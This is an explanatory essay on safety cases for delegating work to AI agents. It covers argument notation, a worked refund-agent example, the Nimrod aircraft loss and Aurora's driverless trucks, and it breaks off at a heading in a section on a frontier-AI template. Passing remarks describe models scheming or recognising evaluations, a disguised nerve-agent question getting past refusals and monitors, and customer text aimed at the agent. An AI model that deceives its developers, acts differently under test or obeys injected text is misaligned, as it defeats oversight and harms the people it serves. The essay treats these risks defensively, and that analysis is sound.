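# Safety cases for delegating tasks to AI agents: claims, evidence, authority and audit

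## What a safety case is, and what delegating a task to an AI agent involves

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation, rail and defence write safety cases before decisions to build, buy, license or operate a system, and developers of self-driving vehicles now do too. "Assurance case" is the broader term for such an argument about any critical property, including security and reliability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes the definition in the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a specific application in a specific environment.

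Safety cases grew out of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance used to mean following design rules for each type of product. After the accidents, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the demand for an explicit argument dates from the 1970s, and the practice of organising that argument into claims and evidence dates from the 1990s.

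Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, scope, arguments and evidence. The objectives define what counts as safe enough. In their example for a general-purpose AI model, the risk is unacceptable if the model has a one in ten million or higher chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. Unlike a compliance file, a safety case must have an outcome as its objective. "We tested the system with the best available methods" describes a process, and it becomes part of a safety case only when someone argues why those tests mean that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the system is considered unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument.

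The developer usually writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. According to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Critics have long complained that adequate cases are very hard to write or review, and that inadequate ones give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners believe in them. The argument for using them therefore rests more on the discipline the format imposes than on any measured fall in accidents.

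*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases now feature in the safety policies of leading AI developers and in international research agendas. Much of this work concerns catastrophic risks. A company that lets a language model issue refunds or book travel faces smaller risks, but it can use the same kind of argument.

### Writing the argument down

The most widely used notation for drawing such arguments is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines six core elements and a mark for branches that the author has not developed:

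| Element | Symbol | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, in a full sentence that is either true or false | The press is acceptably safe to operate in this plant |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that connects a goal to the goals below it | Argue hazard by hazard |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Fault tree for hazard 1 |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a goal or strategy | The hazard list |
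| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | The list contains every credible hazard |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for choosing a goal, its wording or a strategy | The industry standard permits this approach |
| Undeveloped element | Hollow diamond under a goal or strategy | A branch with no argument beneath it | "Operators have adequate training", with nothing below |

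Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point, since a claim would then support itself. The standard requires a solution to be a noun phrase, such as "test report 14", because a report is not itself a claim about the system. The author must write the claim into the goal above it, where a reviewer can challenge it. An assumption applies to the entire argument beneath it, so one unsupported sentence near the top of the tree can matter more than any test result at the bottom.

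None of this makes an argument true. The standard warns that GSN only documents what an author asserts.

Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* sets out a plainer notation, which the British safety firm developed. A claim is a statement that a reader can judge true or false, such as "unit testing is complete". An argument describes the approach that supports the claim, such as considering each subsystem in turn, and writers can leave it out if the approach is obvious to the intended readers. Evidence is a reference to something like a hardware reliability analysis. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as a rule that connects known or assumed facts to the claim. A CAE claim roughly corresponds to a GSN goal, an argument to a strategy and evidence to a solution. Both notations can be used without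 a diagram. Yu and colleagues, for example, print one partial safety case both as a GSN diagram and as structured prose.

### Warrants and defeaters

Subclaims seldom establish the claim above them on their own. The argument also needs a warrant, or side-claim, which states why the step from the subclaims to the claim is justified. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a hypothetical case about cyberattacks. The claim is that detecting a new type of attack and taking the AI model offline will take at most seven days. Three subclaims each cover one of the activities involved. All three can be true and the claim still false if the people responsible for one activity wait before starting the next, so the paper adds a warrant that the activities follow one another without delay. The warrant changes the step from an inductive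 one, in which the subclaims only make the claim more likely, to a deductive one, in which the claim must be true if the subclaims and the warrant are true.

A step from evidence to a claim also needs a warrant. In the same case, a successful test of the emergency shutdown supports the subclaim that the shutdown works. The warrant is that the test resembled real conditions, and evidence that staff will not follow the protocol under pressure casts doubt on it.

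A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Barrett and colleagues sort defeaters by which of these they cast doubt on. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a fault in the evidence, such as careless recording of test results. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, the test results may be accurate, but the engineers tested an earlier version of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby also count insufficient evidence as an undercutting defeater.

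In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in which the requirement is that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. They trace defeaters to infeasible requirements, incorrect assumptions, incomplete evidence, gaps in context and unforeseen interactions. They also stress that new defeaters surface long after the first version of the safety case, during regulators' audits and routine maintenance.

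Bloomfield and Rushby compare the search for defeaters to the search for hazards in safety engineering. The comparison is apt because people who write a safety case are trying to support the system, which makes them prone to confirmation bias. Once somebody raises a defeater, the writers can show that it is mistaken, or change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies. If they can do neither, they can record it as a residual doubt for the decision-maker to accept or refuse. GSN marks a challenge with a dashed arrow and each defeated element with a cross, so successful objections stay visible in the diagram.

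### Ability, permission and answerability

Delegation is the transfer of a task together with authority, responsibility and accountability. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the word in this sense and contrasts delegation with merely splitting a job into smaller parts. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Authority is what the principal has explicitly permitted the agent to do, on which resources, for how long and for what purpose.

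Ability, permission and answerability are easily separated in practice. A customer-service agent with an unrestricted payment key can pay out £5,000 even if its principal has permitted payments only up to £100. If it does, the company has to explain the payment and bear the loss. Engineers can measure ability by testing the model with its tools, but such tests can't establish permission, which depends on an act by somebody entitled to grant it. Law, contracts and company rules determine who is answerable.

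*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between authorisation and attribution. Authorisation means ensuring that a principal has sanctioned each agent to act, and that permissions keep the right scope when they are delegated and throughout the agent's life. Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents and principals that caused it. Authorisation requires permission sets and ways to revoke them, while attribution requires logs of what happened, and an organisation can easily have one without the other.

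A working credential does not prove permission either. An engineer with no right to commit company money can still create a key that moves it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that existing technical proposals link an agent to a user or company only in software. It proposes registering each agent as a legal object tied to an identified legal person and backed by signed instruments, so that the credential's authority matches what the principal legally granted.

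The definition of delegation includes accountability, which is hard to apply to an AI agent. A manager can discipline an employee, and a client can sue a contractor, but a language model has no job to lose and no assets to pay damages from. Singapore's regulator, IMDA, therefore insists in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that humans must remain accountable, but it acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes a compromise in which an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data are limited, and a human must approve its work at significant checkpoints. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that decision-makers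 can answer for a deployment only if they understand it well enough.

### What an agent consists of

An agent is a language model together with the instructions, tools and permissions that let it take actions. The model only produces text, some of which is requests to use a tool, for example to look up an order or send a payment. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result for the model's next step. A gate is software outside the model that checks each proposed action and blocks those that break a rule.

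A safety case for an agent therefore covers one deployment, meaning a specific combination of model, instructions, policies, tools, permissions and environment. Changing any part makes a new deployment. Lee and colleagues explain why such changes are a bigger problem for AI agents than in older engineering. A traditional safety case assumes that the same inputs give the same outputs and that engineers can freeze the assessed configuration until the next design change. A language model's behaviour can shift with its prompt, with further training (fine-tuning) or with the software around it, and developers discover some of its capabilities only after training. Many companies also rent their model from a supplier, who may update it without notice and so leave the company with a safety case for a system it no longer runs.

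Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from software testing to show how evidence can stop applying. Engineers want to rely on a test oracle, which judges whether a test's outcome is correct, because it performed well on the previous version of the system. If some requirements have changed since then, that record is no evidence that the oracle will judge the changed ones correctly. An agent's test results can become outdated in the same way. If a returns policy changed this month, ten thousand correct decisions under last month's policy are poor evidence that the agent will apply the new one correctly.

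### An illustration: a shop's refund agent

The shop in this example and its figures are invented. The shop sells household goods online and wants an agent to handle refund requests for three months. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the shop's written policy, and then pays a refund of up to £100 or passes the request to staff. Customers make both valid and invalid requests, and the agent issues about 2,000 refunds a week.

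The safety case, as an indented list with GSN labels, looks like this:

- Goal (top-level claim): From 1 March to 31 May, letting the agent refund up to £100 per order on the shop's own orders will cost the shop no more than £1,000 a week on average in wrong refunds, and no more than £20,000 in any single week.
  - Context: the deployment, with a version number for the model, instructions, refund policy, tools, permissions and order system.
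  - Context: a refund is wrong if the shop's policy, correctly applied to the true facts, would have given the customer less or nothing. The loss is the excess.
  - Assumption: the agent issues about 2,000 refunds a week throughout the period.
  - Justification: the finance director accepts these losses because paying staff to do the same work costs more.
  - Strategy: argue separately about the grant of authority, actions outside it, actions inside it, the records and the response to errors.
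    - Goal A: a named person validly granted the agent its authority.
      - Solutions: the signed grant; the company's register of who may commit how much money.
    - Goal B: no action outside the grant can take effect.
      - Solutions: the gate's rules and test results; an inventory of every key and route that reaches the payment system.
    - Goal C: wrong refunds within the grant are rare enough.
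      - Solutions: test results on past requests with known answers; a staff review of a random sample of live refunds.
    - Goal D: an auditor can reconstruct every action from records that the agent cannot alter.
      - Solutions: the access settings of the record store; an exercise in which an outsider rebuilds a week of refunds and compares it with the bank statement.
    - Goal E: staff notice errors, stop the agent and repair the damage in time.
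      - Undeveloped: the shop has yet to hold its first shutdown drill.

Goal A concerns people and documents, so testing the model provides no evidence for it. If the engineer who set up the payment key also signed the grant, but the register gives them no authority to spend, goal A fails even if every refund goes through smoothly.

For goal B the shop needs a gate that compares each proposed payment with the order. The gate's £100 limit has to apply to the total paid on each order, because if it applied only to single payments, the agent could settle a £300 claim with three payments of £100. The inventory of keys matters just as much, because a gate on one route to the payment system can't stop payments made through another.

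Goal C covers what a gate cannot catch. A £45 payment on a real order passes every rule even if the customer broke the vase and the policy excludes breakage by customers. *LEANGUARD* (2026) illustrates how a written policy divides between enforceable rules and judgement. It takes the customer-service policies for retail, airlines and telecoms in τ²-bench, a set of test tasks for agents, and formalises only the part that software can enforce when the agent calls a tool. That part came to 45 rules across 43 tools, written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The experiments score compliance with the rules separately from task completion. The refund shop needs the same separation, because an agent can obey every enforceable rule and still pay the wrong people.

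How rare is rare enough? Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong and the average loss on a wrong one is £40. Then the expected loss is

2,000 refunds × 0.01 × £40 = £800 a week,

which is within the £1,000 that the shop accepts. At the same volume and average loss, the limit corresponds to an error rate of 1.25%, so goal C has little slack. A short clean test would not settle it. An agent that errs on 1% of requests has about a 61% chance of getting fifty independent test requests right, and one that errs on 3% still has a 22% chance. Bloomfield and Rushby's criterion for good evidence is that it should discriminate between a claim and its negation, and fifty passes discriminate weakly.

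A spending cap limits the worst possible loss but does not reduce the expected loss in a normal week. The £100 limit applies to each order's refund but not to the number of refunds, so a faulty agent could approve thousands of refunds in a night. Suppose the gate also halts payments once they reach £15,000 in any 24 hours. If refunds average £40 overall, the shop normally pays out £80,000 a week, or about £11,400 a day, so it cannot set the cap much lower without turning away customers with valid claims. With this cap, the shop could lose at most £105,000 in a week, if every refund were wrong and payments reached the cap every day. In a normal week the total stays under the cap, so 1% of refunds are still wrong and the expected loss is still £800.

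A loss of £105,000 is far above the £20,000 that the top-level claim allows for a single week, and only goal E can bring it under that limit. If staff notice a runaway agent and stop it within 24 hours, the cap limits the loss from the fault to £15,000, and ordinary errors on the other days add less than £1,000. Repair is less certain, because the shop can ask for a refund back but may not get it. Tomašev and colleagues class a financial trade as irreversible and drafting an email as reversible, and a refund falls between the two. Goal D supports repair as well as later audits, because staff need to know which refunds were wrong to reclaim the money or measure the error rate.

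The step from A through E to the top-level claim needs its own warrant, such as that every loss that matters comes from a refund the agent should not have paid. A reviewer could object that customers also suffer a loss when the agent refuses their valid refund requests. The top-level claim leaves this loss out, so an agent that refused everybody would satisfy it. Barrett and colleagues, in the 2025 paper on confidence, acknowledge a similar gap in their cyberattack example, which counts only monetary harm. The shop can widen the claim to include wrong refusals or state openly that the claim covers only the shop's money.

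The shop also needs to consider how confident it should be in its claims. Goal C includes a claim that the error rate is 1%. Confidence is the degree of belief that the claim is true, and it can be high or low whatever the error rate. Doubts accumulate as claims combine. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in a fragment with seven components required 99.3% confidence in each, treating the components as independent and all necessary. By the same calculation, the shop would need about 99% confidence in each of its five subclaims to be 95% confident in the whole. Bloomfield and Rushby would place little trust in the absolute figures and advise against numerical estimates in most cases, but doubts still accumulate without exact figures. Strong test results for goal C are therefore not enough to support the top-level claim while goal E is undeveloped.

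## Two safety cases from engineering: the Nimrod aircraft and Aurora's driverless trucks

The refund shop marks the unfinished branch of its safety case as undeveloped so that nobody mistakes it for a finished one. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft also had unfinished branches, but the people responsible signed it off as complete. In 2006, one of the aircraft caught fire in flight.

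### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in mid-air over Helmand province in Afghanistan when a fire broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach. The aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, and all 14 people on board died. The Secretary of State for Defence asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he reported his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

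Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and met the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried very hot air. Engineers had created this hazard in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, connecting an extra air-conditioning system to it in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. The duct and the fuel valve were both working as designed, so a search for broken parts would have missed the danger, which came from placing working parts next to each other. Finding hazards of this kind is one of the main reasons to write a safety case.

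Regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). None of the aircrew or engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had taken part, and very few knew the document existed.

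According to the Review's executive summary, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" at handover. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct, was one of those left both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ did so without reading any of them. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". After the Review came out, BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, 2009).

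Three organisations had nominally checked the safety case, but the second and third relied on the first, which removes most of the value of having three. Three reviewers who each miss a given error 20% of the time will all miss it in fewer than 1% of cases if they work independently, but in 20% of cases if two of them simply trust the other.

The finished parts of the argument were no better than the open ones. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the ministry set up after the Review, lists several claims that were false when the authors wrote them:

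| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft in service | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects this zone | The zone had neither | A look inside the aircraft |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for air conditioning | A conversation with any crew |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was absent in places and was in poor condition elsewhere | An inspection |
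| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | By 2006 couplings were leaking about once a fortnight | The maintenance records |

A reader could find the last error with simple arithmetic. If one leak per million flying hours is the rate for the whole aircraft, a fleet would need nearly 3,000 aircraft permanently in the air to have a leak every fortnight. The first error may have done more harm, because a reader who believes that a suppression system exists has less reason to think hard about fire. Someone with no expertise in safety arguments could have found all of these mistakes by comparing the document with the aircraft.

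Haddon-Cave traced the carelessness to a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case thought they were recording something everybody already knew.

A long service record is evidence, but using it to support a claim about next year assumes that next year's flying will resemble the past. That assumption was weak for the Nimrod. By 2006 the aircraft was older, flew more intensively and had refuelling equipment that it lacked in 1980, so most of the record came from a system that differed from the one in service. There was also a warning in November 2004, when a duct on another Nimrod ruptured while the safety case was still being prepared.

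Even a fully relevant record without accidents only puts an upper limit on the accident rate. If accidents happen at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. A fleet's record of 300,000 hours without an accident therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one accident per 100,000 hours. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that has worked for a year without a serious error.

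### Leveson's objection and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sees the Nimrod as an example of a fault in the safety case method itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a working paper whose argument had circulated since 2011, Leveson (2016) objects that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. They may be entirely sincere, which makes this confirmation bias hard for them to correct. Leveson would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. The bias can also spread to reviewers, who tend to check the steps of a fluent argument and may miss a fatal hazard that it leaves out. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and cites research suggesting that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

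Some defenders reply that the bias isn't peculiar to safety cases. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer from it as badly. A related post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that companies present the same case for the same equipment under both regimes, and that assessors who work with safety cases show no systematic bias. This is useful testimony from practice, but it comes from one correspondent, who would find it hard to notice a bias he shared with his colleagues. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, dismiss some of the criticisms, such as the claim that engineers only ever write the case at the end of development, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible.

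The better reply is to build opposition into the process. The search for defeaters described in the previous section assigns someone to attack the argument, which is close to what Leveson wants. On the Nimrod, this would have worked only if that person had talked to aircrew or read a maintenance log, because the argument was internally coherent enough. Independent review has the same limitation. QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems and still read nothing. Haddon-Cave found the same pattern in an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

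Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable if people use them properly. He wanted the ministry to rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would set out to manage risks and not to defend a conclusion. The ministry would write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and keep them short and easy to understand. Haddon-Cave also warned that the top goal in a GSN diagram is the conclusion its author hopes to reach, so the author may shape the argument to fit it. He had seen diagrams that were yards long and impressive mainly for their complexity. He endorsed a change of wording proposed by John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two specialists at the University of York, under which a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and list the places where they are not yet controlled well enough.

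These reforms are sensible, but adopting them has not been enough to fix the problem. The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to his statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009). Years later, the Military Aviation Authority still found that an aircraft's safety case was "all too often" a collection of evidence with nothing connecting it to a claim.

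There is little evidence on how much good well-written safety cases do. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, points out that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea oil industry and have ceased since the industry adopted safety cases. The regulations date from 1992, four years after the Piper Alpha platform exploded and killed 167 people. Luck alone is unlikely to explain three decades without such an accident. If the average rate had stayed at, say, one every ten years, the chance of none in thirty years would be about 5%. But companies also changed much else about how they ran their platforms after the disaster, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the safety cases. This gap in the evidence is not unusual, since Habli and colleagues note that nobody has established whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost. For a company deciding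 whether to trust an agent, having a safety case should therefore count for little until somebody has checked its contents.

### Aurora's framework

Aurora, an American company that develops self-driving trucks, had no thirty-year record like the Nimrod's, and it could not have acquired one by testing. To show by mileage alone that fatal crashes happen less than once in 100 million miles, a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, by the same arithmetic as for the aircraft. When Aurora started its driverless service, its system had driven about three million miles with people on board to supervise it. Most of the safety argument therefore had to rest on something other than the absence of accidents.

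Aurora published the top four levels of its argument as a Safety Case Framework. The top-level claim is that "Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five branches support it, and slides by Aurora (2024) give the number of claims in each:

| Branch | What Aurora has to show | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| G1 Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation | 239 |
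| G2 Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe when something breaks | 45 |
| G3 Continuously improving | The company evaluates and resolves every identified issue that poses an unreasonable risk | 57 |
| G4 Resilient | It is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | 79 |
| G5 Trustworthy | The company itself is trustworthy | 40 |

Just over half of the 460 claims concern normal driving. The other branches are more relevant to the Nimrod, where the most serious failures were organisational. A contractor hiding open hazards is a failure under G5, and changing nothing after a duct ruptures is a failure under G3. A safety case that covered only the machine would have no place to record either failure.

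The framework is a template for safety cases. For each vehicle and product milestone, Aurora selects the claims that apply and collects evidence for each. Aurora explains in a conference paper that the framework specifies what the finished argument must achieve and leaves the engineering teams to decide how. Aurora must select the claims again when it moves the system to another make of truck. This resembles the rule that changing any part of an agent makes a new deployment, although Aurora can reuse evidence that still applies.

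The third branch shows how the argument connects to evidence. G3 is the claim that Aurora resolves safety issues. The claim beneath it, G3.1, is "Safety performance indicators are measured, analyzed, and used to monitor safety". A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a claim, with a threshold that signals that the claim may be false. As an invented example, suppose that another part of the case assumes that trucks brake sharply for no good reason at most once in 10,000 miles. The indicator would be the rate of such braking on the road. To support G3.1, Aurora would need records that it calculates the rate correctly, a review of the method, and an audit showing that somebody acted when the rate crossed the threshold. Aurora names test results, peer reviews and audits among its kinds of evidence. If the Nimrod safety case had attached an indicator to its figure for fuel leaks,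 the indicator would have crossed its threshold almost immediately.

Outsiders cannot follow the branch any further, because the public framework contains the claims but not the thousands of items of evidence behind them. Aurora's *Guiding the industry* stresses that the lowest-level claims must be detailed, testable and backed by hard evidence. It credits this approach for the company's success in "closing" its own safety case, which means deciding that the evidence for every relevant claim is sufficient. In slides for an earlier presentation, *An Overview of the Safety Case Framework*, Lieu (2021) wrote that an "argument without evidence is baseless". The public can judge whether Aurora chose good claims, but has to trust the company that the evidence supports them.

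### Driving without a person in the cab

Aurora announced on 1 May 2025 that it had closed its safety case and begun regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. At first the trucks drove without a human only by day and in good weather. Engineers call such limits the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which they have designed the system and gathered evidence. The claim that the trucks are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads" applies only within this domain. Without that limit, evidence from one Texas motorway would have to support a claim that also covers icy mountain passes.

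Aurora has since tightened some limits and loosened others. Later in May 2025 the truck manufacturer PACCAR asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat, because PACCAR's base vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed but maintained that this observer, who did not drive, was unnecessary for safety. In July it extended driverless operation to the night, and in October it added a route between Fort Worth and El Paso. Each extension needed new evidence, since a clean record in daylight is a poor guide to how well the sensors detect a dark object at night.

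PACCAR's request shows the difference between a safety argument and permission. The company, whose product the trucks depended on, was unwilling to have them run with an empty driver's seat, and that was enough to change how they operated. The request did not refute any claim in Aurora's safety case. Texas did not require a regulator to approve the case before launch, so Aurora both wrote the argument and decided that it was good enough. In 2025 the legislature passed a law requiring companies to obtain state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles.

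### What UL 4600 requires

Aurora drew on voluntary industry standards when it wrote its framework. The standard that deals most directly with safety cases for self-driving vehicles is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. UL 4600 requires a developer to produce a safety case with explicit claims, arguments and evidence, covering the vehicle, the supporting infrastructure and the product's life from design to disposal. It contains long lists of topics, including hazards and common mistakes, and the developer has to address the required ones or explain why they do not apply. It doesn't prescribe a sensor, a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

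Several of its requirements address weaknesses in the Nimrod's safety case. The developer must define the operational design domain and argue that the vehicle will remain safe if it leaves that domain, for example when fog forms mid-journey. A sufficiently independent assessor must examine the case. The developer must also monitor safety performance indicators after launch and revise the argument when they contradict it, so the case cannot be left unused as the Nimrod's was.

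Conformity to UL 4600 shows that a safety case covers the right topics in an acceptable form. Someone must still judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Long lists also bring a danger that Kelly identified in older industries, where safety case writers worked through a standard clause by clause and lost sight of whether the argument was convincing. The lists are most useful for finding defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong.

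### Operating conditions and granted authority

An agent's authority resembles a truck's operating conditions in some ways. The refund agent's grant limits it to certain orders, amounts and dates, much as the truck may drive only on certain roads in certain weather. Both kinds of limit make the safety argument manageable, because nobody has to show that the system is safe in all conditions. Both also require a way to detect when the system reaches a limit, and a safe response. The truck can pull over, and the refund agent can pass the request to staff.

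Operating conditions describe where engineers have evidence that the truck can drive safely, so they concern ability, while authority concerns permission. After PACCAR's request, Aurora stopped running its trucks with an empty driver's seat, though it still believed they could run that way.

The comparison with the refund agent breaks down because Aurora can learn much more about its setting in advance. Before it removes the human, it can drive the road from Dallas to Houston as often as it likes, map the lanes, measure the gradients and count the junctions. Roadworks and debris will still appear unexpectedly, but they do so within a setting that engineers have studied, and they obey the laws of physics. The refund agent's setting consists largely of text that strangers write. A customer can send a plausible lie, a forged email from the manager or a sentence worded as an instruction to the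 agent, and engineers can't list every possible message. Such text can also reach the agent through its tools, since an order-lookup tool may return what a customer typed into the delivery notes.

People also adapt to an agent, whereas roads and weather do not adapt to a truck. If one customer finds wording that gets him an undeserved refund, he can use it again and post it online. An error that occurred once in 10,000 test requests could then occur in a large share of next week's requests. Test results for an agent reflect the mix of requests people were sending at the time, and fraud can change that mix overnight.

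The limits of an agent's competence are also harder to detect. Aurora can measure visibility with instruments and set a threshold below which the truck must stop, but no instrument measures how much a customer's message differs from those in the shop's tests. The shop can tell the agent to pass unusual cases to staff, but then the model has to identify the cases it is likely to misinterpret. A separate classifier could help, although it would need its own evidence and might fail on the same messages.

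Engineers can survey only one part of an agent's world, the actions it can take. The gate can check an amount or an order number without interpreting the customer's message. So the nearest equivalent to Aurora's map is the shop's inventory of keys and routes to the payment system. Like the map, the inventory has to match the real system, and one forgotten payment key would make it as misleading as the Nimrod's nonexistent fire suppression system.

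## A frontier AI safety argument drawn in Goal Structuring Notation

Aurora published its claims but kept the evidence private. A worked example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York, runs from a top-level goal down to the evidence. However, it is a template, and every result is a blank such as "X%". The example concerns a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the most advanced ones in use.

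### From the top-level goal to the evidence

The top-level goal is that the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. Curly brackets mark these terms as blanks for the developer to fill in, with suggestions in context boxes. Catastrophic impact might mean large-scale, irreversible physical damage from malicious use, or a widespread loss of control. The operational context might be a public API or critical transport infrastructure.

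The strategy beneath this goal is to argue about each hazardous event on a list. The example develops two. One is output that helps people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while hiding different ones. For each event there is a goal that the risk is "sufficiently controlled", and this goal rests on three subgoals, which are that the developer has put sufficient controls in place during development, at deployment and after deployment. The CBRN branch ends in these claims and types of evidence:

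| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Steps taken before training limit the model's ability to produce CBRN content | Filtering the training data cut harmful output by X% compared with earlier models |
| Later training limits the output of what the model has learned anyway | Training on human feedback cut such output by X% |
| Written rules and oversight limit such output | Testers needed more than X hours to find a jailbreak, meaning a way round the safeguards |
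| Identity checks keep malicious users away from the content | Tiered access; keys for further training go only to identified organisations |
| Monitoring after deployment detects such output | Results of monitoring, with a control rate of X% |

With controls at several stages, one control can catch what another misses. If some weapons material survives the filter, later training may teach the model to refuse questions about it, and monitoring may catch any answers it still gives. But the controls may not fail independently. A user who disguises a question about nerve agents as one about pesticides could get past both the model's refusals and the monitor.

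The branch on deceptive alignment begins with a choice between two published definitions, because researchers disagree about what the term covers. Its evidence includes training methods that make a model's stated reasoning more faithful, studies of how often a model internally recognises that it is being evaluated, and checks of automated monitoring against human judgement. It also includes deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before answering. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that this method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The York researchers treat the remainder as a risk that the developer may decide to accept. The studies of whether a model recognises evaluations affect everything else in this branch, because if it does, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

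Even with the percentages filled in, the argument would be incomplete, because the diagram has no box for the threshold at which a risk counts as "sufficiently controlled". Suppose that filtering cuts harmful answers by 90%, from one in 1,000 relevant requests to one in 10,000. A million such requests would still produce 100 harmful answers, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage one answer can do. The top-level goal is also stronger than the goals beneath it. A developer can control a risk sufficiently and still suffer the catastrophe, so the top-level goal should state that the risk is acceptable, not that the catastrophe will never happen.

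The example also contains assurance claim points, drawn as black squares. Each one links part of the argument to a separate argument for having confidence in that part. One concerns whether the list of hazardous behaviours is complete and relevant, which is open to question because the list consists of two events followed by "etc".

The notation marks both undeveloped branches, like the refund shop's goal E, and uninstantiated elements, which still contain a blank such as "X%". A developer who fills in the blank with "90%" may still have no argument for why 90% is enough.

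### What the York researchers think is missing

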